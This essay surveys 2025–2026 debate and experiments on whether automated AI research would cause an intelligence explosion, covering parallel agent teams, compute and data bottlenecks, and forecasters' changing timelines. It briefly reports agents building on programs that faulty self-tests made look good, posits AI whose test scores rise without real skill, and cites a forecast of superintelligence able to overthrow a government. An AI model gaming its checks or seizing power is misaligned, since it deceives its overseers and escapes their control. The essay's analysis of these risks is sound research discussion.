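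*AutoScientists* (2026) describes AI agents that did a small part of this work on nanochat, a program for training a small language model. In each experiment, an agent changed the program and ran it for five minutes on one chip. The score was the number of bits the trained model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. The agents formed three teams, one each for the model's structure, the training schedule, and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Their seven improvements ranged from changing the initial values of the weights to changing the size of the last training steps.

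Choices like these interact. A new optimizer can change which step size works best, so the agents may have to search for a step size again. Each training run is also a long chain of updates that must happen in order. One chip can do 288 five-minute runs in a day, but a new leading model can take months to train. At three months each, only four such runs can be done one after another in a year. Researchers therefore test ideas on small models first, although some techniques show their full value only with more computing power and data.

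### The scarcer of two inputs

Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from a difference between making things and discovering them. A company that doubles its workers, land and machines can at least double its output by doing everything twice, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery between them. Adding researchers therefore speeds up progress only if somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

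Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, calls the means of doing this *parallelization technology*. One example is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Another is an accurate simulator of a robot factory, which would let engineers test many changes at the same time. Without such a simulator, no number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

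In the model, effective research is the smaller of two quantities: the research effort available, and the effort that current parallelization technology can put to use. In the form that economists often use for technological progress, the growth rate of software quality A is

c × E^λ / A^β, where E = min(available effort, usable effort)

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so available effort grows in proportion to A. If all that effort is usable, progress accelerates whenever r = λ/β is greater than 1.

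Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used a model of this kind with no limit on usable effort. It estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. That implies an r above 1. Trammell accepts that such estimates are informative, but argues that the outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

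1. If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual prediction of an explosion stands.
2. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than steady exponential growth requires, the explosion still happens but takes longer.
3. If it improves only fast enough for exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing endless acceleration.

The differences can be large. In the invented example below, each doubling of software quality doubles the number of AI researchers, but the next doubling takes 1.75 times as much research as the last. The first doubling takes a month.

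| Growth in usable effort per doubling | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12.5 percent shorter | 5.9 months |
| 1.9 times | 8 percent shorter | 7.1 months |
| 1.75 times | the same length | 10 months |
| 1.5 times | 17 percent longer | 22 months |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. In the last row, progress slows even though the number of AI researchers doubles every time.

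We can't tell from history which row to expect. Trammell thinks progress has usually been limited by a shortage of researchers rather than of ways to use them, so the limit on usable effort has seldom mattered. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same weights and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in usable effort. The limit could start to matter again if the number of AI researchers then kept growing quickly.

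### Chips and the remaining human work

A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, however well the researchers coordinate. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this limit one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that, if computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output, the limit reduces r by a factor of about three, to below 1. Doubling the number of researchers would then raise effective research by 26 percent, since 2^(1/3) is 1.26.

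Forethought replies in its 2025 report that better algorithms also shorten training runs and let experiments use less computing power, so the same chips can do more of them. This helps most if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. In its 2026 essay on data, Forethought concedes that software progress might be only half as fast if the computing power used for training stopped growing. That would halve r, which could well prevent an explosion.

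People could also hold back the research if AI can't do every task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that, with L human researchers and a share α of research tasks automated, research capacity cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

however many chips there are. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others. If σ is 0.5, automating 90 percent of tasks allows at most 100 times the capacity of the people alone, and automating 99 percent allows at most 10,000 times. The last few percent of tasks therefore matter enormously. Similarly, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

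### More agents on one problem

Trammell suggests measuring the limit on usable effort by giving ever larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Several experiments from 2026 come close to this.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four separate agents on nanochat, at the same total cost. Both arrangements averaged 0.980 bits per byte over three runs. But each of the four agents had only a quarter of the budget, so they could have finished in about a quarter of the time by working in parallel. On three other tasks, the four agents got better results than one.

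*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to eight agents on 30 machine-learning competitions. Each agent had its own chip, and all of them drew on and added to a shared collection of programs. The scores below are the average percentage of human competitors each team would have beaten.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
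| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Eight agents did at least as well in three hours as one agent did in 24, using the same total chip time, so the work divided almost perfectly for this range of scores. After a day or more, however, there was no clear difference between four agents and eight. The long-run gain depended on sharing between agents. When eight agents worked separately and only the best program counted, they improved quickly but levelled off at the single agent's score.

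Reliable grading mattered about as much as the number of agents. When eight agents tested their own programs, their score was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours. Lucky data splits and faulty tests made some bad programs look good, and the agents then built on those programs. The scores in the table come from a fixed test whose answers the agents could not see.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports that going from one agent to fifteen cut the elapsed time by a factor of 6.6 to 7.3, about half of a perfect fifteenfold speed-up. The best number of agents varied by task.

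Limits were clearer in larger groups of agents. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 100 agents for twelve hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up programs for AI chips and writing formal proofs. When the agents worked alone and only the best result counted, 50 agents achieved at least 81 percent of the gain that 100 agents did.

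A simple formula explains why. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent scores is

μ + σa_N

where a_N is roughly √(2 ln N) for large N. Its exact value is about 2.5 for 100 agents and 3.9 for 10,000. A hundredfold increase in agents therefore adds only 1.4 standard deviations to the best result.

Teamwork raised the mean score, and ten agents who shared notes on a forum usually did better than the best of ten who worked alone. Ten such teams beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On one task, formalising a difficult mathematical proof, the best of the 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. But a single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested this, and worse than a single team of 64.

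The experiment included only a few runs with the largest teams, and the forum's index showed those teams only the newest posts and the ones they had not read. A better forum might have let 100 agents work together productively. If so, the experiment measured how well this particular forum supported parallel work, not a permanent limit.

On a task about classifying items in a network, doubling a single agent's time from six hours to twelve raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours, at the same cost as one agent working for twelve, scored about five points more.

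Some work can benefit from many more agents. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to recreate pandoc, a program that converts documents from one format to another. A single agent passed 34 percent of the tests, compared with 51 percent for 128 agents and 55 percent for 1,024. Each doubling of the number of agents added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that. But recreating an existing program is easier to divide among agents than research is, because people have already decided what each part should do.

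The largest known group of agents worked on new mathematics. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a group of about 10,000 agents running at once. People did some of the coordination by choosing which version of the problem each group worked on, moving agents between problems and passing insights between groups. OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much the size of the group helped.

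### Copies that think alike

Adding researchers helps less when they all have the same ideas. Trammell argues that copies of a model would share the same biases even if each were as clever as Einstein. A hundred such copies might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than Einstein and one physicist who thought differently, such as Niels Bohr.

The formula for the best of N scores gives a rough sense of how much this could matter. If the results of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the gain from picking the best of N falls from σa_N to

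σ√(1 − ρ) × a_N

With a correlation of 0.9, the best of 100 copies is about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, which is slightly worse than the best of three independent researchers of the same ability.

Current AI research agents tend to think alike. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents worked out how to turn a base model into a useful assistant, and their result matched the version released by the model's developer. They mostly recombined known methods and settled on one recipe early. They checked that their training data had the right form but rarely that it was correct, and more agents of the same kind would probably share this habit.

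Communication can make agents even more alike. In one of the ten-agent teams that Wang and colleagues studied, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads progress quickly in a small team, but in a team of 100 it can leave almost every agent working on the same solution. Communication also doesn't reliably prevent agents from duplicating work. *Stateless Language Agents* describes two agents that wrote the same feature of a program, then overlapped again on the next one even though one had posted a note claiming it.

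Giving copies different jobs helps. In all seven comparisons in *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their results and had specialised roles wrote programs for AI chips that ran with 1.3 to 33.9 percent less delay than programs from agents that only shared results.

A coordinator can help or hurt a team of AI agents. When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of each team, the teams did worse than agents working alone, because the other agents had to wait for the coordinator and could share findings only through it. In *Stateless Language Agents*, removing the coordinator's assignments reduced progress in every comparison. That coordinator started afresh each time from a summary of the results and accounted for less than 1 percent of the text the whole system processed. Good coordination therefore seems possible, but it takes design work. Trammell expects companies will eventually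 be able to train AI teams to be more varied in their thinking than human teams.

### Techniques that nobody has written about

Even a well-coordinated team has to master what it discovers. Forethought gives two reasons this would become harder once AI does the research, both due to the loss of human help.

The first concerns new techniques. Models know the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs as well as the original paper. If AI systems invent something equally important, they will have no such material to learn from. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". AI systems might match people on existing techniques but fall behind on the ones they invent.

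Adding a write-up of the new technique to the training data would help only a little, because models learn slowly from a few texts. AI systems could write many varied examples, but this takes computing power, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human writing. The model that learned the programming language Q, for example, still failed most of its test problems after training with solved examples. But the best models can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than people, so they may be at little disadvantage with techniques simple enough to learn within one session.

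The second reason is the human-quality ceiling. Above it, AI systems have to construct better examples themselves, for instance by thinking about a problem for a very long time and then training the next model on the solution. This is exploration, since a system has to find the solution before a model can learn from it. Forethought adds that forecasts of an explosion may be too fast because they extrapolate past software progress, much of which may have come from better data. But data in many areas are already close to the ceiling, so if progress in those areas has not slowed, the ceiling probably has little effect.

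Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because both would slow every step by about the same proportion. In its example, an intelligence explosion without the slowdowns would take four months to go from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the slowdowns, these steps might take six months and one and a half months. Forethought would be surprised if the slowdowns more than doubled the explosion's total length.

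This reasoning works for delays that scale with the length of the step, but fixed delays have a different effect. The table extends Forethought's example by two steps, each a quarter as long as the one before, and adds an invented case in which every step takes an extra month.

| Step | No delay | Every step 50 percent longer | Every step one month longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 6 months | 5 months |
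| 2 | 1 month | 1.5 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 0.25 months | 0.38 months | 1.25 months |
| 4 | 0.06 months | 0.09 months | 1.06 months |

With the fixed delay, steps get shorter at first but never take less than a month. Retraining could cause such a delay. If a company has to spend a month training a new model before its AI researchers can use a new technique well, any step that depends on such a technique will take at least a month. Acceleration could continue only if training runs also became shorter, as Forethought expects in its 2025 report. The report's claim about equal slowdowns therefore depends on training and experiments speeding up along with the thinking.

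The handicap could grow with each step if new techniques build on earlier ones that people never explained, because human writing would then cover less and less of the subject. It could also disappear once AI systems learn as efficiently as people, which is when Forethought expects the paradigm tax to end. After that, AI might master new techniques faster than any human, because thousands of copies could practise them at once.

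Reed, who expects data shortages to be a bigger obstacle, told Transformer that the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion because AI systems need data to master research itself. Forethought partly agrees about the stage when AI systems are still learning to do research, because training data contain plenty of code but much less that demonstrates research taste.

### Whether copies can pool research taste

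Sourbut argues that research taste comes mostly from experience in a field. If so, AI systems should acquire it most easily in AI research, because an AI company produces relevant experience every time it runs an experiment and can study exactly where its AI researchers go wrong. Trammell lists better taste as one way automation could speed up research even if extra copies of an AI researcher added little.

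Copies of a model could also pool far more experience than any person has. Suppose a field needs 1,000 experiments to make its next advance. A human researcher might take part in ten of them, while a model could train on the records of all 1,000. The model's advantage would be smaller than a hundred to one because the researcher would also learn about some of the other experiments from colleagues.

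Taste also goes out of date. A sense of which changes tend to improve a Transformer may not help much with whatever replaces it. A reader commenting on Forethought's essay argues that keeping up as the field advances requires learning taste from few examples. The reader thinks there is a good chance that AI progress cannot accelerate on a fixed stock of chips until AI learns roughly as efficiently as people do.

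Recent experiments suggest that a long record of past attempts does not by itself give agents better taste. Tan and colleagues found that agents became more cautious as they built up a history on a programming contest problem. Before a team's memory was first wiped, its typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and its reasoning per attempt fell to about a quarter of the earlier amount. Tan and colleagues then tried two ways of continuing with a team that had stopped improving. The team gained 1.4 percent with its history intact, but 9.2 percent, at less than two-thirds of the cost, when they wiped everything except the best program.

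Wiping memory also worked on nanochat, where a team of four agents that did so three times reached 0.961 bits per byte, compared with 0.980 for agents that kept their memory. Similarly, the coordinator in *Stateless Language Agents* made better progress with a short summary of what had worked and failed in each direction than with the full record.

None of these experiments tested the strongest form of pooled taste, because the agents' weights never changed. The agents had notes about earlier experiments, and notes are a poor way to pass on a skill. Training a model on thousands of research records might teach it to choose better experiments, provided the records included the failures and the reasons for trying each idea.

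### How much faster AI research could become

Forethought roughly estimates how much AI progress would speed up once AI systems working alone could do as much AI research as people working alone. Because the two have different strengths, together they might supply ten times as much useful thinking as people alone. If thinking accounts for about half of research progress and computing power for the other half, software would improve about three times (√10) as fast. AI progress as a whole would be about twice as fast.

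A company could be getting a lot of help from AI with its research even if its models improve no faster than before. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a steady rate of progress takes more research every year, and AI may be supplying the increase.

Faster coding alone may save less time than it seems to. If writing code takes 30 percent of a project's time and waiting for training runs takes most of the rest, an AI system that wrote the code instantly would make the project only about 1.4 times faster.

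## Whether exploration would slow a fast takeoff

In a *fast takeoff*, AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within months or a few years. Forecasts of a fast takeoff usually begin with automated AI research, where a computer can run and grade most trials. But an AI system could excel at AI research and still not know how to run a hospital. The length of a takeoff therefore depends partly on how AI systems would learn skills outside AI research.

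### What *AI 2027* assumes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeoff at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In January 2027, OpenBrain pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. It also trains its model almost continuously on video games, coding problems and research problems. By March it has a superhuman coder, but research taste is still hard to train because feedback is slower and data are scarcer. OpenBrain therefore gives a thousand copies of the model a few hundred chips and a research problem, and scores them on how impressive their progress is.

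In *AI 2027*, AI systems are better than any person at AI research by September 2027. They are also quickly closing the gap with people in learning efficiency, though they still use computation about 4,000 times less efficiently than a human brain. By the end of the year, they surpass everyone at every task. Efficient learning in this scenario comes from automated research, so people don't have to discover it first. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

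In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the estimates behind the story. For each step, they guessed how long people would need without AI and how much AI would speed up the work.

| Step | People alone | Speed-up from AI | With AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, or possibly none | 5 to 25 times | About 4 months |
| To a vastly superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | About 4 months |
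| To superintelligence at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | About 2 months |

The uncertainty is enormous. Their 80 percent range for the last milestone runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

The last step includes the move from AI research to every other kind of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this move takes only about half as much progress as the step before it, because many of the skills should transfer. They then apply an AI speedup of at least 250 times to the whole 95 years. If 1 percent of those 95 years went to waiting for results from the outside world, the wait would add more than 11 months to a step they estimate at two months.

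They answer a similar objection by arguing that one slow task doesn't set a fixed limit on research, because a better researcher chooses more valuable experiments. They also expect synthetic data to ease any shortage of human data. Better choices can reduce the number of experiments, but if a necessary experiment takes a year, the research will take at least a year.

The AI 2027 scenario leaves most physical work until later. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explains that a takeoff inside data centres avoids most physical bottlenecks, such as regulations and factory construction times, until superintelligence exists. Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the rapid growth in robots and factories follows in 2028.

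### What its authors expect now

The story's authors considered 2027 the most likely year for these events when they published it in April 2025, though their median dates were somewhat later. Progress at first lagged behind the story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that it was moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

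Their forecasts then moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their dates had moved only slightly earlier by August.

The biggest shift came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, a system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

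Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put events five months ahead of the original story. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

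### Forethought's argument, step by step

The METR report concerns AI research. Getting from there to other work takes a further argument, which Forethought sets out in its 2026 essay on data:

1. Automated researchers compress many years of AI progress into about one, and develop a way of learning that needs as few examples as people do, or fewer.
2. That way of learning also works in other fields, even though the researchers developed it mostly on digital tasks.
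3. People in each job record their work for a few months, which gives the AI systems enough examples to learn from.
4. Competition persuades companies to provide the data, so AI learns to automate most work in competitive industries within about a year of the software intelligence explosion.

For the first step, Forethought points out that people already learn efficiently, so an efficient method must be possible. It lists four possible routes: better training algorithms, better learning within a session, synthetic data, and entirely new approaches. It isn't sure that training algorithms will reach human efficiency, because it is unclear how much more efficient they have become so far. Learning within a session looks more promising, since the best models already work out small unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people.

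Reed doubts the first step because most past gains in efficiency seem to have come from better data rather than better algorithms. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, tested this on public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Patel reports in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the data explained more of the progress than the designs did. But the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which AI researchers produced without being experts in any other field. Automated researchers could continue that work in a data centre. Because filtering can't supply data that nobody has recorded, the result supports Forethought's argument more for known skills than for new capabilities.

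### Whether ways of learning transfer

The second step depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, although a network that has mastered chess is useless at Go. Researchers developed the Transformer to process language, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, the human brain evolved for life on the savanna, but people also use it to do string theory.

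Forethought argues that AI companies are in a much better position than evolution, which did not select people for their ability to do physics. A company can develop a learning algorithm on mathematics and code, then test whether it also learns World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software or an obscure government computer system. If it fails, the company can change the algorithm and try again. An algorithm that handles such different digital tasks would probably handle many physical ones too.

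These examples show that a way of learning can work in a new field, but not how much practice it needs there. AlphaZero's algorithm transferred to Go, but AlphaZero still had to play millions of games to learn it. People who understand string theory have had years of teaching, based on centuries of written physics. The examples are also partly selected for success, since few people remember the designs that, unlike the Transformer, worked only for translation.

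Reed raises a different objection, that automated researchers could not tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a realistic and varied set of test problems. This seems too pessimistic about digital work, where the available tasks are already extremely varied and AI could create many more. The objection is stronger for work that depends on other people. An algorithm that quickly learned a hundred pieces of software could still be slow to learn what makes a patient follow a doctor's advice.

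### What 300 years of recordings would contain

The third step relies on Forethought's estimate that 1,000 people in one job could record about 300 years of experience in four months. Multiplying 1,000 people by a third of a year gives about 333 years, or more than eight 40-year careers. A learner as efficient as a person should need much less experience than that to reach an ordinary professional level.

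The experience is broad, but each recording covers only four months. None covers a two-year project from start to finish, or shows whether a decision made in the first month had turned out well by the twentieth. A company could partly solve this by recording people at different stages of similar projects. It would still need older records to connect decisions with results, and those often leave out why someone made a choice.

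Some skills are also specific to a single role. Forethought accepts that an AI system would have to learn these more slowly, by following the one person who does the job, as an apprentice would. Reed expects such difficulties to add up. In an interview with Transformer, Reed imagined every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and helping the AI when it got stuck. Reed thinks that collecting enough data to begin would take months, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. Such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

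Businesses might also refuse to share their data, because an AI trained on it could help their competitors. AI companies currently attract business customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought suggests that an AI company could pay a business more than it expects to earn in profit, perhaps in shares, or train a model that only that business may use. An exclusive model protects the business but slows learning, because the AI company can't pool data from many firms.

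Managers who want to keep running their own company, employees who resist being replaced, or legal obstacles could stop either deal. Forethought responds that firms can't put off adopting AI for long once a competitor has adopted it. This is plausible for software or advertising but much less so for courts and public hospitals, which is why the one-year estimate covers only competitive industries.

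### Progress in an isolated data centre

Reed's main claim is that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that systems in a data centre cut off from the economy would have little to practise on except their own tests. Reed expects their scores to keep rising without the systems becoming much better at actual work. Reed calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

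To show how much data matter, Reed asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed. Reed guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work. Reed argues that AI companies now lack comparable data for most other tasks, and a more efficient learner doesn't help if there is nothing to learn from. For example, Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. An AI system could help engineers improve a drone, but Reed doubts that it could design the best one without advice from the front or seeing its prototypes crash.

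The need for exploration is a good argument against a takeoff in which AI systems become superhuman at everything inside a sealed data centre. It is weaker against Forethought's version, where the systems leave the data centre and learn from people at work. Even OpenBrain pays for recordings. People still disagree about how much real experience the systems would need, and how much of it could be recorded or simulated, since a simulator may miss the facts that matter.

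### Narayanan's speed limit

In their 2025 conversation, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the same question in terms of ordinary products. A travel-booking agent has to encounter real failures to learn from them. This slows development because somebody has to wait for the failures and customers don't want to suffer them. Narayanan thinks AI can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers writing a rule for each, but that it will often have to learn while doing real work inside organisations.

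Narayanan adds that the consequences of mistakes matter separately from how easy the data are to collect. A poor research report wastes a few minutes of the reader's time, but buying the wrong plane ticket wastes money, so people will give an agent fewer chances to practise buying tickets.

Cotra replies that practice on games, code and simulations might reduce the amount of real experience needed. To illustrate, 10 million attempts at video games might allow a system to become a lawyer with 10,000 real examples instead of 10 million. If each example is a week of legal work, 1,000 lawyers could supply 10,000 examples in ten weeks, but would need about 190 years to supply 10 million.

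No one has measured how large this saving is. Cotra said good tests were hard to find because outsiders seldom know what a model has seen in training. ARC-AGI-3 is one answer to that problem because its games are new, and the best models' success on them supports Cotra's view. But a mistake in these games loses at most a move, so they don't address Narayanan's point about cost.

### A search with year-long trials

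Recordings are much less useful for a new capability that depends on a chain of slow experiments. Suppose the potters want a glaze that survives outdoors all year, and nobody has ever made one from their materials. Each test takes a year, and they need 10,000 tests in ten rounds, with each round building on the results of the last.

The total times below follow from the bound given earlier. In this invented example, each copy can test one pot at a time, and using five rounds instead of ten requires ten times as many tests.

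| Copies | Tests | Rounds | Time per round | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 1 year | 100–110 years |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 5 | 1 year | 5 years |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 5 | 1 month | 5 months |

Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 saves at least 90 years, but increasing it further to a million saves no more time. Only the last two rows fit into a takeoff of one year. Both require a way to find out in a month what used to take a year, such as a chamber that freezes and thaws a pot every few hours. Somebody would also have to check that pots fail in the chamber for the same reasons as they do outdoors, and the most direct check takes a year.

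Recording every living potter wouldn't change how long a pot has to spend outside, but it might give the AI systems enough background knowledge to need fewer rounds. Fast thinking would also save time. If human researchers spent three months analysing each round and planning the next, ten rounds would take an extra two and a half years, and AI could save most of that.

AI development has its own delays. Training each new model takes months, and according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), bringing a new chip technology into production takes many months and building a chip factory takes years. In the story, OpenBrain avoids waiting for new training runs by updating the same model every day. Forethought expects all these delays to shrink as AI speeds up technology.

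Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects very rapid progress but agrees that having to run some experiments one after another will still delay AI's effects on the world, according to Transformer. Reed cites his prediction that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in a decade. That would be a five- to tenfold speed-up, which is extraordinary for medicine but far smaller than the 250- to 2,000-fold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast for AI research.

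### Large effects from a few skills

A slow search for new glazes or medicines need not delay a takeoff's most important effects. Cotra distinguishes between the moment when AI can replace people in every job and the moment when it first has explosive consequences somewhere. Replacing people in every job depends on the slowest professions, such as the heavily regulated fields of medicine and law, but explosive consequences can begin in whichever field moves fastest. Cotra is especially worried about harmful uses, because criminals don't wait for regulators or reluctant customers.

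AI systems may be able to have a large effect using only known skills. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's model of February 2027 is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but the company can run thousands of copies at once, which the Department of Defense considers a critical advantage. Together, the copies can have a large effect without discovering a new kind of attack.

Narayanan accepts that there will be serious risks before AI can do every job, but expects its effects on the economy to spread over decades. As AI takes over some tasks, people's jobs shift towards the tasks it can't yet do. He also thinks defenders are in a fairly good position in cybersecurity, while protection against pandemics is terrible even without AI. So the two disagree partly about which field would be first, and whether its defenders could use AI as well as its attackers could.

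*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of a forecast by Christiano, an AI safety researcher. This forecast also concerns power rather than mastery of every job. If nobody slows development, Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. A system could plausibly do that while still knowing less about some trades, such as pottery, than the people who are good at them.

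### Who has changed their mind

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that AI companies' own behaviour counted against a fast takeoff. The companies were building special training environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel, which Patel argued would be pointless if models were soon going to learn on the job.

By November 2026, Patel expected AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) gives three main reasons:

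- AI had improved astonishingly fast at mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from school competitions, and in 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours.
- AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that AI is good at. A company can test whether a new training method works without needing a theory of why, and many advances combine ideas that researchers already have.
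- AI was already speeding up AI research. Besides the METR report, Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

Patel still doubts that current models learn well. In the reply to objections, Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do the job of Patel's video editor. However, Patel now expects AI research to fix this sooner. A year of automated research might bring as much progress as the period from GPT-3 to GPT-6, when models improved at nearly everything.

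In January, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. Cotra concluded that the January forecast was much too conservative.

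Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, remains more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a November discussion with Kokotajlo, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 percent. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, doubts that better software alone can produce a long acceleration if the stock of chips and non-synthetic data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo gives the explosion a more than 50 percent chance and thinks that AI's inefficient use of data will "melt away" once AI research is automated.

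Nearly all the new evidence behind these changes comes from software, mathematics and AI research, where trials are quick and easy to grade. It is good evidence that automated AI research is closer than most people thought, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI would then learn other work, because Reed and Narayanan also expected AI to do best where practice is easy.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

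A fast takeoff would be more likely if models needed much less real experience to learn each new job than the one before. Suppose an AI company needs 10 million examples to teach a model accounting, 100,000 to teach it insurance and 1,000 to teach it law. Cotra's prediction about transfer would then be coming true. If every profession needed about as many examples as the last, Reed's view would be much more plausible.

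Narayanan would be most convinced if a company developed a real-world ability almost entirely in a laboratory and it then worked outside. Narayanan's examples are driving a car, planning a wedding, and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. Narayanan's view would also change substantially if AI companies let their own systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. Anthropic's 26 percent figure is a step in that direction, but it covers only research and development.

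Patel suggests measuring how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, or testing whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. A high score in the game wouldn't be enough to show which forecaster is right. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam within a year, and to fold laundry with a robot at about human speed, but he still puts full automation around 2040. The number of hours of practice the model needed would be more informative than whether it won.

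AI companies' spending also fits Reed's view that they still have to teach models skills one at a time. According to Transformer, these companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. If models began to learn efficiently on the job, much of that spending should become unnecessary. Reed instead expects companies to take over whole lines of business so that their models can practise in them.

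The most direct test would be how long AI takes, after automating AI research, to reach expert performance in fields with slow feedback. If AI automates its own research in 2027, Kokotajlo would expect most other cognitive skills to follow within months. Forethought would expect AI to automate most work in competitive industries within about a year of the software intelligence explosion. If AI systems still needed years of deployment to become good managers or drone designers, despite having far better learning algorithms, that would be strong evidence for Reed and Narayanan's view.
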